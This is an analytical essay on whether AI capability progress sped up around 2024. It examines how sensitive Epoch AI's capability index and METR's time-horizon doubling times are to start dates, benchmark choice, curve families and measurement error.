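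Ho and colleagues had data on only a handful of models released between 2019 and 2023. Developers tested those models on the benchmarks of the time, many of which have since saturated. Running those models on today's benchmarks would add little, because most scores would be close to zero. To extend its series back to December 2021, Epoch AI had to accept some models with only three benchmark scores instead of four. It went no further back because it had just two models from 2019 and 2020.

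The resulting estimates are imprecise. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model that Microsoft and Nvidia released in January 2022, has an estimated score of 110, with a range from 94 to 127, and the top of that range is above GPT-4's score. In Ho and colleagues' extended data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.0, although many users found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the sparse early data may partly explain this. They also note that people saw many strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would have made the second step feel smaller.

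These loose estimates determine the slope before the break. Only six of Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models precede the break, and four of those came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. The next record was GPT-4 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which scored less than one point higher.

The table shows how the two slopes change with the model at which the series begins. It uses Epoch AI's published scores up to December 2025, and the two lines are joined at a breakpoint fixed at 8 April 2024.

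| First record in the series | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 8.7 |

The first row roughly reproduces Epoch AI's own result. The slope after the break barely changes from row to row, while the slope before it varies fivefold. The last two rows differ by a single model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored almost 17 points lower. It counts as a record only because the series starts in 2023, since GPT-3.5 had scored about ten points higher than LLaMA-65B a year earlier. Ho and colleagues' main analysis also starts in 2023, so their series probably begins with LLaMA-65B or a similar model.

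Starting the series at GPT-4 causes the opposite problem, because it leaves out the large jump to GPT-4 but includes the year of slow progress that followed. The long series from 2021 avoids both problems but relies on the least certain scores.

Epoch AI says that its conclusions do not change substantially without the data from before 2023. Every row of the table does show faster progress after April 2024, but the size of the speedup varies substantially. "Nearly doubled" is one value in a range from less than twofold to more than eightfold, and the value depends largely on which model is first in the series.

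An analyst in 2024 would have had trouble seeing the change. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the records up to the start of September 2024 and extended it. They chose that cut-off, just before reasoning models appeared, to be as unfavourable to the forecast as possible. All the new records after October 2024 came from reasoning models, but the line underestimated the following year's models only slightly.

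### New benchmarks at the time of the break

The set of benchmarks changed along with the models. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in 2024 or later. The oldest of the 22 is OSWorld, a test of computer use from 11 April 2024, three days after the breakpoint Epoch AI found. Scores for models from before the breakpoint come largely from the older tests, and scores for later models come largely from the newer ones.

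Joint estimation can handle this only if ability means the same thing on the older and newer tests and the logistic curve fits both equally well. Many of the newer tests involve coding, mathematics or long chains of steps, and developers trained reasoning models for these same tasks. If the newer tests favour these skills, the index will show faster progress from about the time those tests replace the older ones, even if other skills kept improving at the same rate.

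Agreement with METR's time horizons is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than one would expect. Ho and colleagues point out that METR's doubling time appeared to fall from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times, which is close to their own figure. But METR's tasks come mainly from software work, so a speed-up confined to coding and similar skills would show up in both series. Epoch AI also dated the two speed-ups six months apart, and estimated a 40% speed-up in METR's series, less than half the 85% it found for the ECI.

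### The trend up to November 2026

Most of the data from after the breakpoint now come from 2025 and 2026. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier for reasoning models had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Its trend line for other models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The ratio is about 2.2, but it compares two kinds of model over partly overlapping periods, so it is not an update of the 1.85. The faster pace has lasted, and a straight line was enough to describe the 13 records set by reasoning models up to June 2026.

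The frontier fell slightly behind that line during the summer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in the data had beaten it by 1 September, when the line had reached about 165. An analyst looking only at those months could have reported a pause.

In the autumn, record scores rose above the line again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169, a level the line doesn't reach until December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. That was about six points above the line's value that day, and the line reaches 174 roughly five months later.

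Epoch AI also published a 90% prediction interval for the next record, which allows for uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter of models around the trend line. For 9 November the interval ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was at the upper edge. If the trend had continued unchanged, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty. Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian scoring method in the meantime, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, too little to explain the gap.

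Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up its own development, and add that Fable 5.2's score is "just one data point". That point strongly affects the slope because it sits at the end of the line. Adding it to the 13 earlier reasoning records would raise the slope from about 14 to between 15 and 16 points a year.

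## Epoch's test of acceleration with four measures and eight curves

The case for a speed-up in April 2024 depends on one kind of bent line and a few early models. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI ran a broader test with 128 fits across four measures. The design resembles a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results.

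### Running every reasonable analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis for psychology, where researchers make many small decisions before they have data they can analyse. Their example was a published claim that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Anyone testing this has to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

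Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for each of these five decisions, mostly from earlier papers by the same research group. For the first of two studies, this gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent because they mixed two measures of a woman's cycle length, so 120 remained. The original paper reported a p-value of 0.012. When Steegen et al. ran the same test on all 120 versions of the data, only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second study, 88 of 210 versions did.

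A grid with one cell per combination of decisions shows which decisions matter. In the second study, the result depended heavily on how the analysis classified women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as women in relationships made the effect non-significant in most versions. A clearer question would have removed that decision and cut the number of versions by two-thirds.

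A multiverse analysis has no set threshold for passing, and researchers must use judgment to choose the reasonable options. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, does not replace a multiverse analysis, because it would commit them to only one of the 120 analyses.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method and added a significance test. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one showing the choices that produced it. They re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Combining the reasonable choices of storms, variables and statistical models gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically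 significant.

That agreement on the sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because every specification uses much the same storms. If a few deadly storms happened to have feminine names, nearly all the specifications would reflect it. To measure this effect, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. The p-value for the agreement on sign was 0.156. The real data produced 37 significant specifications, which is no more than chance would produce, since 425 of the 500 shuffles produced at least as many.

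The same test supported a hiring experiment's finding that applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. Eighty-five of the 90 specifications were significant, and the joint p-value was below 0.002.

An analyst could create artificial data in which progress is steady, for example by adding random deviations to a straight line, and see how often the full set of analyses would show a speed-up. Shuffling the release dates would not work, because it would remove the trend itself, not just the acceleration. The software guide *Inference with specification curve analysis* describes a related method that resamples the data after removing the effect under test. The method runs every specification on each resampled data set, which preserves the dependence between specifications.

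### Four measures and sixteen data sets

Epoch AI tested for acceleration using the ECI, METR's time horizon and two indices it built for the test. One covers mathematics and combines MATH Level 5, the OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and results from MathArena, which tests models on competition problems. The other covers WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Both new indices use the same kind of formula as the ECI. The mathematics index applies it to individual questions, so dividing a benchmark into two halves would not double its weight. For WeirdML, Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing and for limits on what a model can achieve:

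corrected score = (raw score − guessing score)/(maximum score − guessing score)

If guessing earns 20% and the best achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%. Raw scores below the guessing score count as zero.

For each measure, Epoch AI used the record-setting models, the main named releases and two daily versions of the records. Suppose the record is 140 on 1 January and 146 on 1 July. The first daily version stays at 140 for six months and then jumps to 146, while the second rises by about one point a month. The second version reduces the influence of release schedules. If a company splits one upgrade into five releases, an ordinary fit to the records includes five data points for that period instead of one, even though the total improvement is the same.

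### Testing the curves on later models

The simplest of the eight curves is a straight line. The "reasoning split" fits one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, and the two lines need not meet. The third curve starts as a straight line and adds a bend if doing so improves the Bayesian information criterion. The other five are smooth curves that can only be straight or bend upwards. They range from a very gentle acceleration to a hyperbola.

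A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. Its method, expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who updates a trend as new models come out:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to an early cut-off date.
2. Predict the later results and measure the errors.
3. Add the next observation to the fit and repeat.

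In this invented example, a new record arrives every six months, with scores of 0, 4, 8, 12, 20, 28 and 36, so the pace doubles after the fourth record. The table gives each curve's prediction for the next score.

| Records in the fit | Actual next score | Straight line | Quadratic | Line with a bend at record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| First 5 | 28 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 28 |
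| First 6 | 36 | 31.2 | 37.2 | 36 |
| Average error | | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No curve predicts the speed-up before it happens. The straight line's forecasts remain too low afterward because it is also fitted to the slow early records. The quadratic does almost as well as the bent line, although the true series consists of two straight pieces. But for five years after the last record, the bent line from the final fit predicts a score of 116 and the quadratic predicts 201.

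Epoch AI's main error measure is the root-mean-square error for all results in the six months after a cut-off, averaged over all the cut-offs. This measure gives large misses extra weight. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance because it wanted forecasts long enough to be useful but had only a short history of data. It also calculated errors for the next result alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

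Epoch AI averaged the errors for the records and the named releases in two ways, by release and by day. This gave six comparisons of the eight curves for each of the four measures, or 24 in all.

Epoch AI tested how secure each winner was by removing one model at a time or, in the daily versions, a continuous tenth of the days. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of "best-performing" curves, so with 20 models or fewer, a single trial is enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. It keeps every benchmark in place, unlike a check that leaves out one benchmark at a time.

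### Faster progress on three measures

The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, the curve that treated reasoning models separately from other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. According to Epoch AI, the broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

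The jump adds a fixed amount to the reasoning line's lead, while the steeper slope keeps widening it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data for the ECI, the lead starts at 4.7 points and grows to 12.7 after one year, so the jump still accounts for over a third of the gap. A smooth curve cannot jump, so it has to bend upwards to reach the higher scores, and its forecasts continue that bend.

Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also doesn't identify what caused the acceleration, because at about the time reasoning models appeared, companies began to use more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. These changes overlap with the reasoning label but do not match it exactly.

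The reasoning split had two advantages over the other curves. Its predictions depend on whether the future model is a reasoning model, which is information the other curves don't use. Epoch AI also included the split in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in June 2024, where the ECI comparison begins, would have had no reasoning models to fit and no particular reason to draw a second line. Cross-validation penalises curves that fit noise, but it doesn't correct for choosing a curve with hindsight.

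The three results also cover many of the same models over the same months, and Ho and colleagues had already included FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the OTIS Mock AIME in the data behind the ECI. As in the hurricane example, agreement between these overlapping results is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent ones. Epoch AI did not report a joint test on artificial data with steady progress, which would show how often three of the four measures would appear to accelerate by chance.

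### The exception of WeirdML

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. One of Epoch AI's two explanations is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, so its benefits may be smaller there.

The second explanation is a lack of early data. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which makes the earlier pace hard to estimate. If each model's score typically differs from the true trend by two points, four models evenly spaced over one year give a slope with a standard error of 2.7 points a year. With seven models at the same spacing over two years, the standard error falls to 1.1.

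The cross-validation also began late. Its first cut-off for WeirdML was January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models. Every result used to test the curves therefore came after the supposed change of pace, and the data used to fit them already included some of the new models. A straight line could do well in this test even if progress had changed speed in September 2024.

If the restricted setting is responsible, the speed-up on the other three measures may depend on tools, repeated attempts or the particular skills that companies train. If the short record is responsible, WeirdML may not be an exception. More results from models released in 2023 would help show which explanation is right, if those models score far enough above the guessing level to be informative.

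### Choices that stayed fixed

Epoch AI used one version of the ECI, one set of METR tasks and one selection of mathematics problems, so the 128 fits don't test how the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Random subsampling had already shown that the ECI's average slope is fairly stable, but that is weak evidence that an estimated change in slope would be stable too. Repeating the fits with ten random selections of benchmarks or tasks for each measure would produce 1,280 fits. If the result held across these fits, one could be more confident that it did not depend on a few newer benchmarks.

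Epoch AI also left the first date of each series fixed. For the ECI, it added an earlier estimate for GPT-3.5, which extended the data back to March 2022. A series that starts at GPT-3.5 gives a much higher slope ratio than one that starts at LLaMA-65B. The least-squares fit gives GPT-3.5's uncertain score as much weight as a well-measured one.

The choice of curves favoured acceleration over slowdown. None of the five smooth curves can level off, and only the reasoning split and the line with an optional bend could have represented a slowdown. The test was therefore unlikely to detect a gradual slowdown, but this does not explain why accelerating curves beat the straight line.

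Epoch AI also kept each measure's scale fixed. It fitted the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so "no acceleration" on that measure means a constant doubling time, not the same number of extra hours each year.

### Whether any capability scale has equal steps

Lewis's August 2026 objection that capability scales lack equal steps applies to all of these measures. In Lewis's example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase between them is larger than all earlier progress from zero to Opus 4.5. But it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more sensible, but the horizons alone do not show that each doubling is an equal gain in capability.

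The ECI has the same problem. Suppose we leave scores up to 137 unchanged and shrink every point above 137 to 6/14 of a point. The reasoning models then gain 6 points a year instead of 14, the same pace as the other models. Every model keeps its rank, and the new scale predicts exactly the same benchmark scores if we redraw each benchmark's curve to match.

If a benchmark is informative only above 137, redrawing its curve on the new scale makes it about 2.3 times as steep, but it is still a logistic curve and so fits the ECI formula. If a benchmark covers both sides of 137, its curve gets a kink, which the formula does not allow. The evidence against the new scale therefore comes from benchmarks that cover both sides, and it depends on the assumption that their curves have no such kink.

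WeirdML covers an unusually wide range of capability. Epoch AI's estimates of its difficulty and slope imply that a model should score 10% at an ECI of about 118 and 90% at about 173. Progress may have been steady on WeirdML V2 but faster on the ECI because the ECI stretched its upper range, or because WeirdML's restricted setting held reasoning models back. One benchmark is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

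### Changing the link function

Lewis separates the choice of link function from the assumption that every benchmark has the same one. The choice probably has little effect on the broad trend, which looks similar even when simple ranks replace ECI scores, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But there is no obvious reason for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks to follow the same curve. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

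Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear link function, in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and stay flat at either end. It explained the scores about as well as the logistic curve, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864, where 1 is a perfect fit. The two also performed similarly in cross-validation.

The two functions can still imply very different distances between models. Going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes 1.9 times as much added ability as going from 27% to 50% under the logistic curve, but less than half as much under the clipped line. Ho and colleagues compared how well the functions fit the scores, but did not report whether the choice of function changed the acceleration. The acceleration could differ even when R² is similar, because small differences near the ends of the range can change the distances between models without much affecting the overall fit.

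Lewis also suggests that the apparent speed-up could have come from the many new benchmarks introduced in 2024, which may favour the skills of reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation.

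Steeper slopes alone do not make progress look faster, because the formula accounts for them. Lewis acknowledges that the newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, and that the ECI may account for this correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. The steeper slopes are consistent with Lewis's explanation, but they aren't evidence for it over these alternatives.

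A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed refitting the ECI with several common link functions to see whether the speed-up still appears. Other proposed checks were to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, and to let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it. Lewis expects the speed-up to remain under other link functions and to shrink only slightly when models are scored only on older benchmarks. Lewis thinks passing these tests would not prove that the scale has equal steps, but failing them would be strong evidence against the speed-up.

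Lewis proposes simulating benchmarks whose curves differ slightly in shape and measuring the false acceleration that results. If small differences can produce a speed-up like the one in 2024, the ECI result is weak evidence. If only distortions much larger than those in real benchmark scores can do so, Lewis's objection matters much less in practice, though it still holds in theory.

Another reader, commenting on Lewis's essay, points out that even temperature scales involve a choice, since someone could treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Scientists and engineers deal with this by checking whether a measurement predicts something they need to know. On this view, a straight line in ECI points is useful if it helps predict which tasks future models will be able to do, whether or not each point represents an equal gain in capability.

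Some comparisons do not need the steps on the scale to be equal. In Epoch AI's September data, o1-mini, a reasoning model released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and GPT-4.5, a conventional model released in February 2025, scored 137.6. Stretching or shrinking parts of the scale would not change their order or the five and a half months between their releases. It also would not change how long each kind of model took to cross the same range of scores. But on the ECI frontier, the conventional models end only one point above where the reasoning models begin, so there is almost no shared range to compare.

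## How METR's doubling time depends on start date and tasks

METR's published doubling time for the time horizon was about seven months in March 2025 and about 3.6 months by November 2026. Between those dates, "about four months" became a common figure for the pace since 2024. A doubling time of m months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/m) each year, which is about 3.3 for seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

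| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

If today's best model had a horizon of one hour, the best model in two years would have a horizon of 11 hours at the slowest of these rates and 102 hours at the fastest. The published doubling time changed partly because of newer models, but also because analysts started the trend at later dates and METR changed the tasks.

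### Moving the start date

The original trend line by Kwa and colleagues ran from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of early 2025, used 170 tasks and gave a doubling time of 212 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the required success rate made almost no difference to the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, which doubled every 213 days.

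This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the relation between them:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the model's success curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it lags by two doublings, or about 14 months. As long as β is similar for all models, the two horizons must double at the same rate. The check therefore shows that the slopes are similar, but it doesn't measure the pace a second time.

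METR kept testing new models on the same 170 tasks until November 2025. By then it had results for 33 models, 17 of them record-setting. Eight months of new models had shortened the doubling time for the whole period by only 16 days, to 196. The figures in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show that starting the trend line later had a much larger effect. That post introduced a revised set of 228 tasks and compared it with the old one. The table gives doubling times in days, with METR's confidence intervals where it published them.

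| Models included | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. "About four months" could refer to either of two doubling times in this table, 131 days (4.3 months) or 109 days (3.6 months).

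Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but according to the online post *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported this. A line fitted to so few models depends heavily on the first one. On the old tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had 9.2 minutes. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out those six months, when the horizon barely grew, and begins just before the next rise.

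The next table shows the size of this effect. Each figure is the average doubling time in days between the starting model and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Starting model | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 172 | 151 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 147 | 116 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 113 | 93 |

Moving the start by 14 months shortens the doubling time by more than a third on either set of tasks. Each of these doubling times is calculated from only two models, but they are close to those from METR's fitted lines.

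The same problem probably explains a disagreement between two estimates from METR's data. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. If the 2025 pace had held until November, the average from January 2024 would have been about 157 days. METR's trend line for nearly the same period gives 109 days. Measuring 2024 growth from the 1 January record includes the standstill before a new model beat that record, while fitting a line only to models released since that date leaves it out.

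A later start is reasonable if the pace changed in 2024, because a trend line starting in 2019 would then average two different rates. But the start date should be based on evidence other than the chart, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, because someone choosing it from the chart will tend to pick the bottom of a flat stretch.

### Changing the tasks

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. It also changed the description or the human time estimate of 53 others, often because a task was confusing or models could score well without solving it. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

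METR retested only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because retesting them would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. With those estimates, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

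The long-run average did not change on the revised tasks, but any trend line starting at GPT-4 became steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Points in the middle of the chart moved down and most of those at the end moved up, so the line for the whole period kept its slope but fitted slightly less well. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the revised tasks. The 20% is the reduction in doubling time; the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

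Each row of the two-model comparisons has the same models in both columns, so the arrival of new models doesn't affect the difference between them. The revision shortens the doubling time by 12% to 21%, which is less than the effect of the later start but enough to matter over several years.

METR notes that the new figure of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This isn't very reassuring, because the old interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept 155 of the 170 tasks, so one would expect a much smaller change. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it updated the set without rigid selection criteria.

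METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. Their horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Revised tasks, Vivaria | Revised tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
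| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That seems right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for the revised tasks, but changing the software alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks by about a third. GPT-4o comes near the start of the trend line from 2024, so lowering its horizon makes the line steeper. From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew tenfold with the old tasks and software and 24-fold with the new tasks and software.

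### Errors in the human times

All these figures depend on how long people need for each task. METR usually has about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the revised tasks, it had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate. The standard analysis treats every task length as exact.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable:

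- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An average over successes ignores people who worked for a long time without finishing, so it makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

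The trend holds up so well because multiplying every task time by the same factor doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic axis. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and all the points move up by the same distance. Models then reach a given horizon earlier. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at four months per doubling.

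An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. One such error, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data, is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Their times would then be shorter than is typical for skilled workers, and the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports. If the longest tasks should count as twice as long and the short ones are correct, the revised tasks would show seven doublings from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 instead of six, and the doubling time would fall from 93 days to 80. That 14% change is larger than any ErnestScribbler found, so the result of less than 10% applies only to the errors tested.

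### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even perfect human times would leave the question of how well they predict difficulty for an AI. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found the flat stretch by replacing METR's assumption of equal steps with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

The log-odds of a success probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), α is the AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all AIs, and t is the human time. The function f can rise quickly or slowly, but it cannot fall. An AI's time horizon is the value of t at which the two terms on the right of the equation are equal. Where f is nearly flat, a small increase in α can make the horizon several times as long.

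Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting the curve on about four-fifths of the 79 task families and predicting results on the rest. Their estimates did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of those AIs, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

On METR's revised tasks, the frontier time horizon rose through the flat stretch, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore begin inside that stretch, and METR's faster doubling time could be an illusion produced by easy progress from 2 minutes to 30.

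Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results is evidence against that conclusion. They plotted each AI's ability, α, over time instead of its horizon, and stretched the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses an AI's results on every task, so a local flat stretch has little influence on it. METR's chart therefore seems to show ability on a scale labelled in minutes and hours.

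Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale to fit METR's numbers, so the match confirms the relative distances between AIs but can't confirm any particular doubling time. If METR's line becomes steeper in 2024, the line for ability does too, and the flat stretch did not cause the bend. They correct how much improvement a given jump in the horizon represents, but do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

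The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human completion time once tasks exceed the current maximum of about 30 hours. If difficulty again barely rose over some range of task lengths, measured horizons could jump with little gain in ability, while a sharp rise in difficulty would make real gains look small.

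### Why the newest models have the widest intervals

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is over 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. For o3, which has a horizon of about two hours on the revised tasks, the top was only 2.7 times the bottom.

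Cotra, who works at METR, gives three reasons for the difference. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, it more often had to guess how long the very long ones would take people, and the best models now solve most of the tasks. In the revised set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The success curve magnifies small differences once a model does well on the longest tasks. If a model succeeds on a share s of tasks that take people t hours, its estimated horizon is

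h = t × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

If the slope β is 1 and every task takes 16 hours, a model that solves half of the tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon rises to 37 hours at 70% success, 64 hours at 80% and 144 hours at 90%. With ten such tasks, the difference between 70% and 90% is two tasks, so luck could easily account for a fourfold difference in the estimate. The estimate also depends on β. At 80% success, the horizon is 40 hours if β is 1.5 and 102 hours if β is 0.75.

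The precision of METR's estimate depends on the number of different tasks. Running an AI more often on the same tasks adds little, because further attempts mostly repeat the first result. If repeated attempts were independent, METR's straight-line model would predict that an AI's runs on a task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. According to Fithian and Nguyen, this happened in 83% of cases.

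METR accounts for this in its intervals by randomly redrawing task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Some redrawn sets contain few of the long tasks that a strong model failed, so the model appears to solve nearly everything and its estimated horizon becomes very long. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

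METR repeats this process separately for each model, so the intervals are a poor guide to the difference between two models. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks was 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.6. But both models attempted largely the same tasks, so if those tasks are unusually easy for AIs, both estimated horizons are too long, and the order of the two models may still be right.

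Small modelling choices also matter more near the top of the range. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its curve fitting, which had included a penalty term by mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Such a penalty usually flattens the fitted curve, and for a model that succeeds on most long tasks, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. The effect on the trend was small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and applying it to Opus 4.5 alone would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 151 days to about 159.

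Leaving out the least reliable estimates makes the doubling time look longer than it is. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, refits METR's data with start dates of 2019 and 2023 and follows METR's rule of excluding models with estimated horizons above 16 hours. Suppose two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and METR measures one at 12 hours and the other at 21. Only the 12-hour estimate enters the fit. Near the cutoff, the rule therefore removes overestimates but not underestimates, which lowers the end of the fitted line. The study's uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they don't include errors from the choice of tasks.

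### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update raised the limit by adding tasks that take people much longer. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. That increase is 4.75 doublings, which would take about 17 months at their reported doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is roughly in line with the 20 months between the two dates.

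METR's own figures from January do not support reading the 3.6-month doubling time as another acceleration after the earlier headline figures of seven and four months. It equals about 110 days, which is almost exactly what the old tasks gave for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from the revised tasks. The horizon has kept growing about tenfold a year, but a new set of tasks can by itself change the doubling time by more than the drop from four months to 3.6. Some accounts mix these figures up. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the result of the original plot, whose headline figure was seven.

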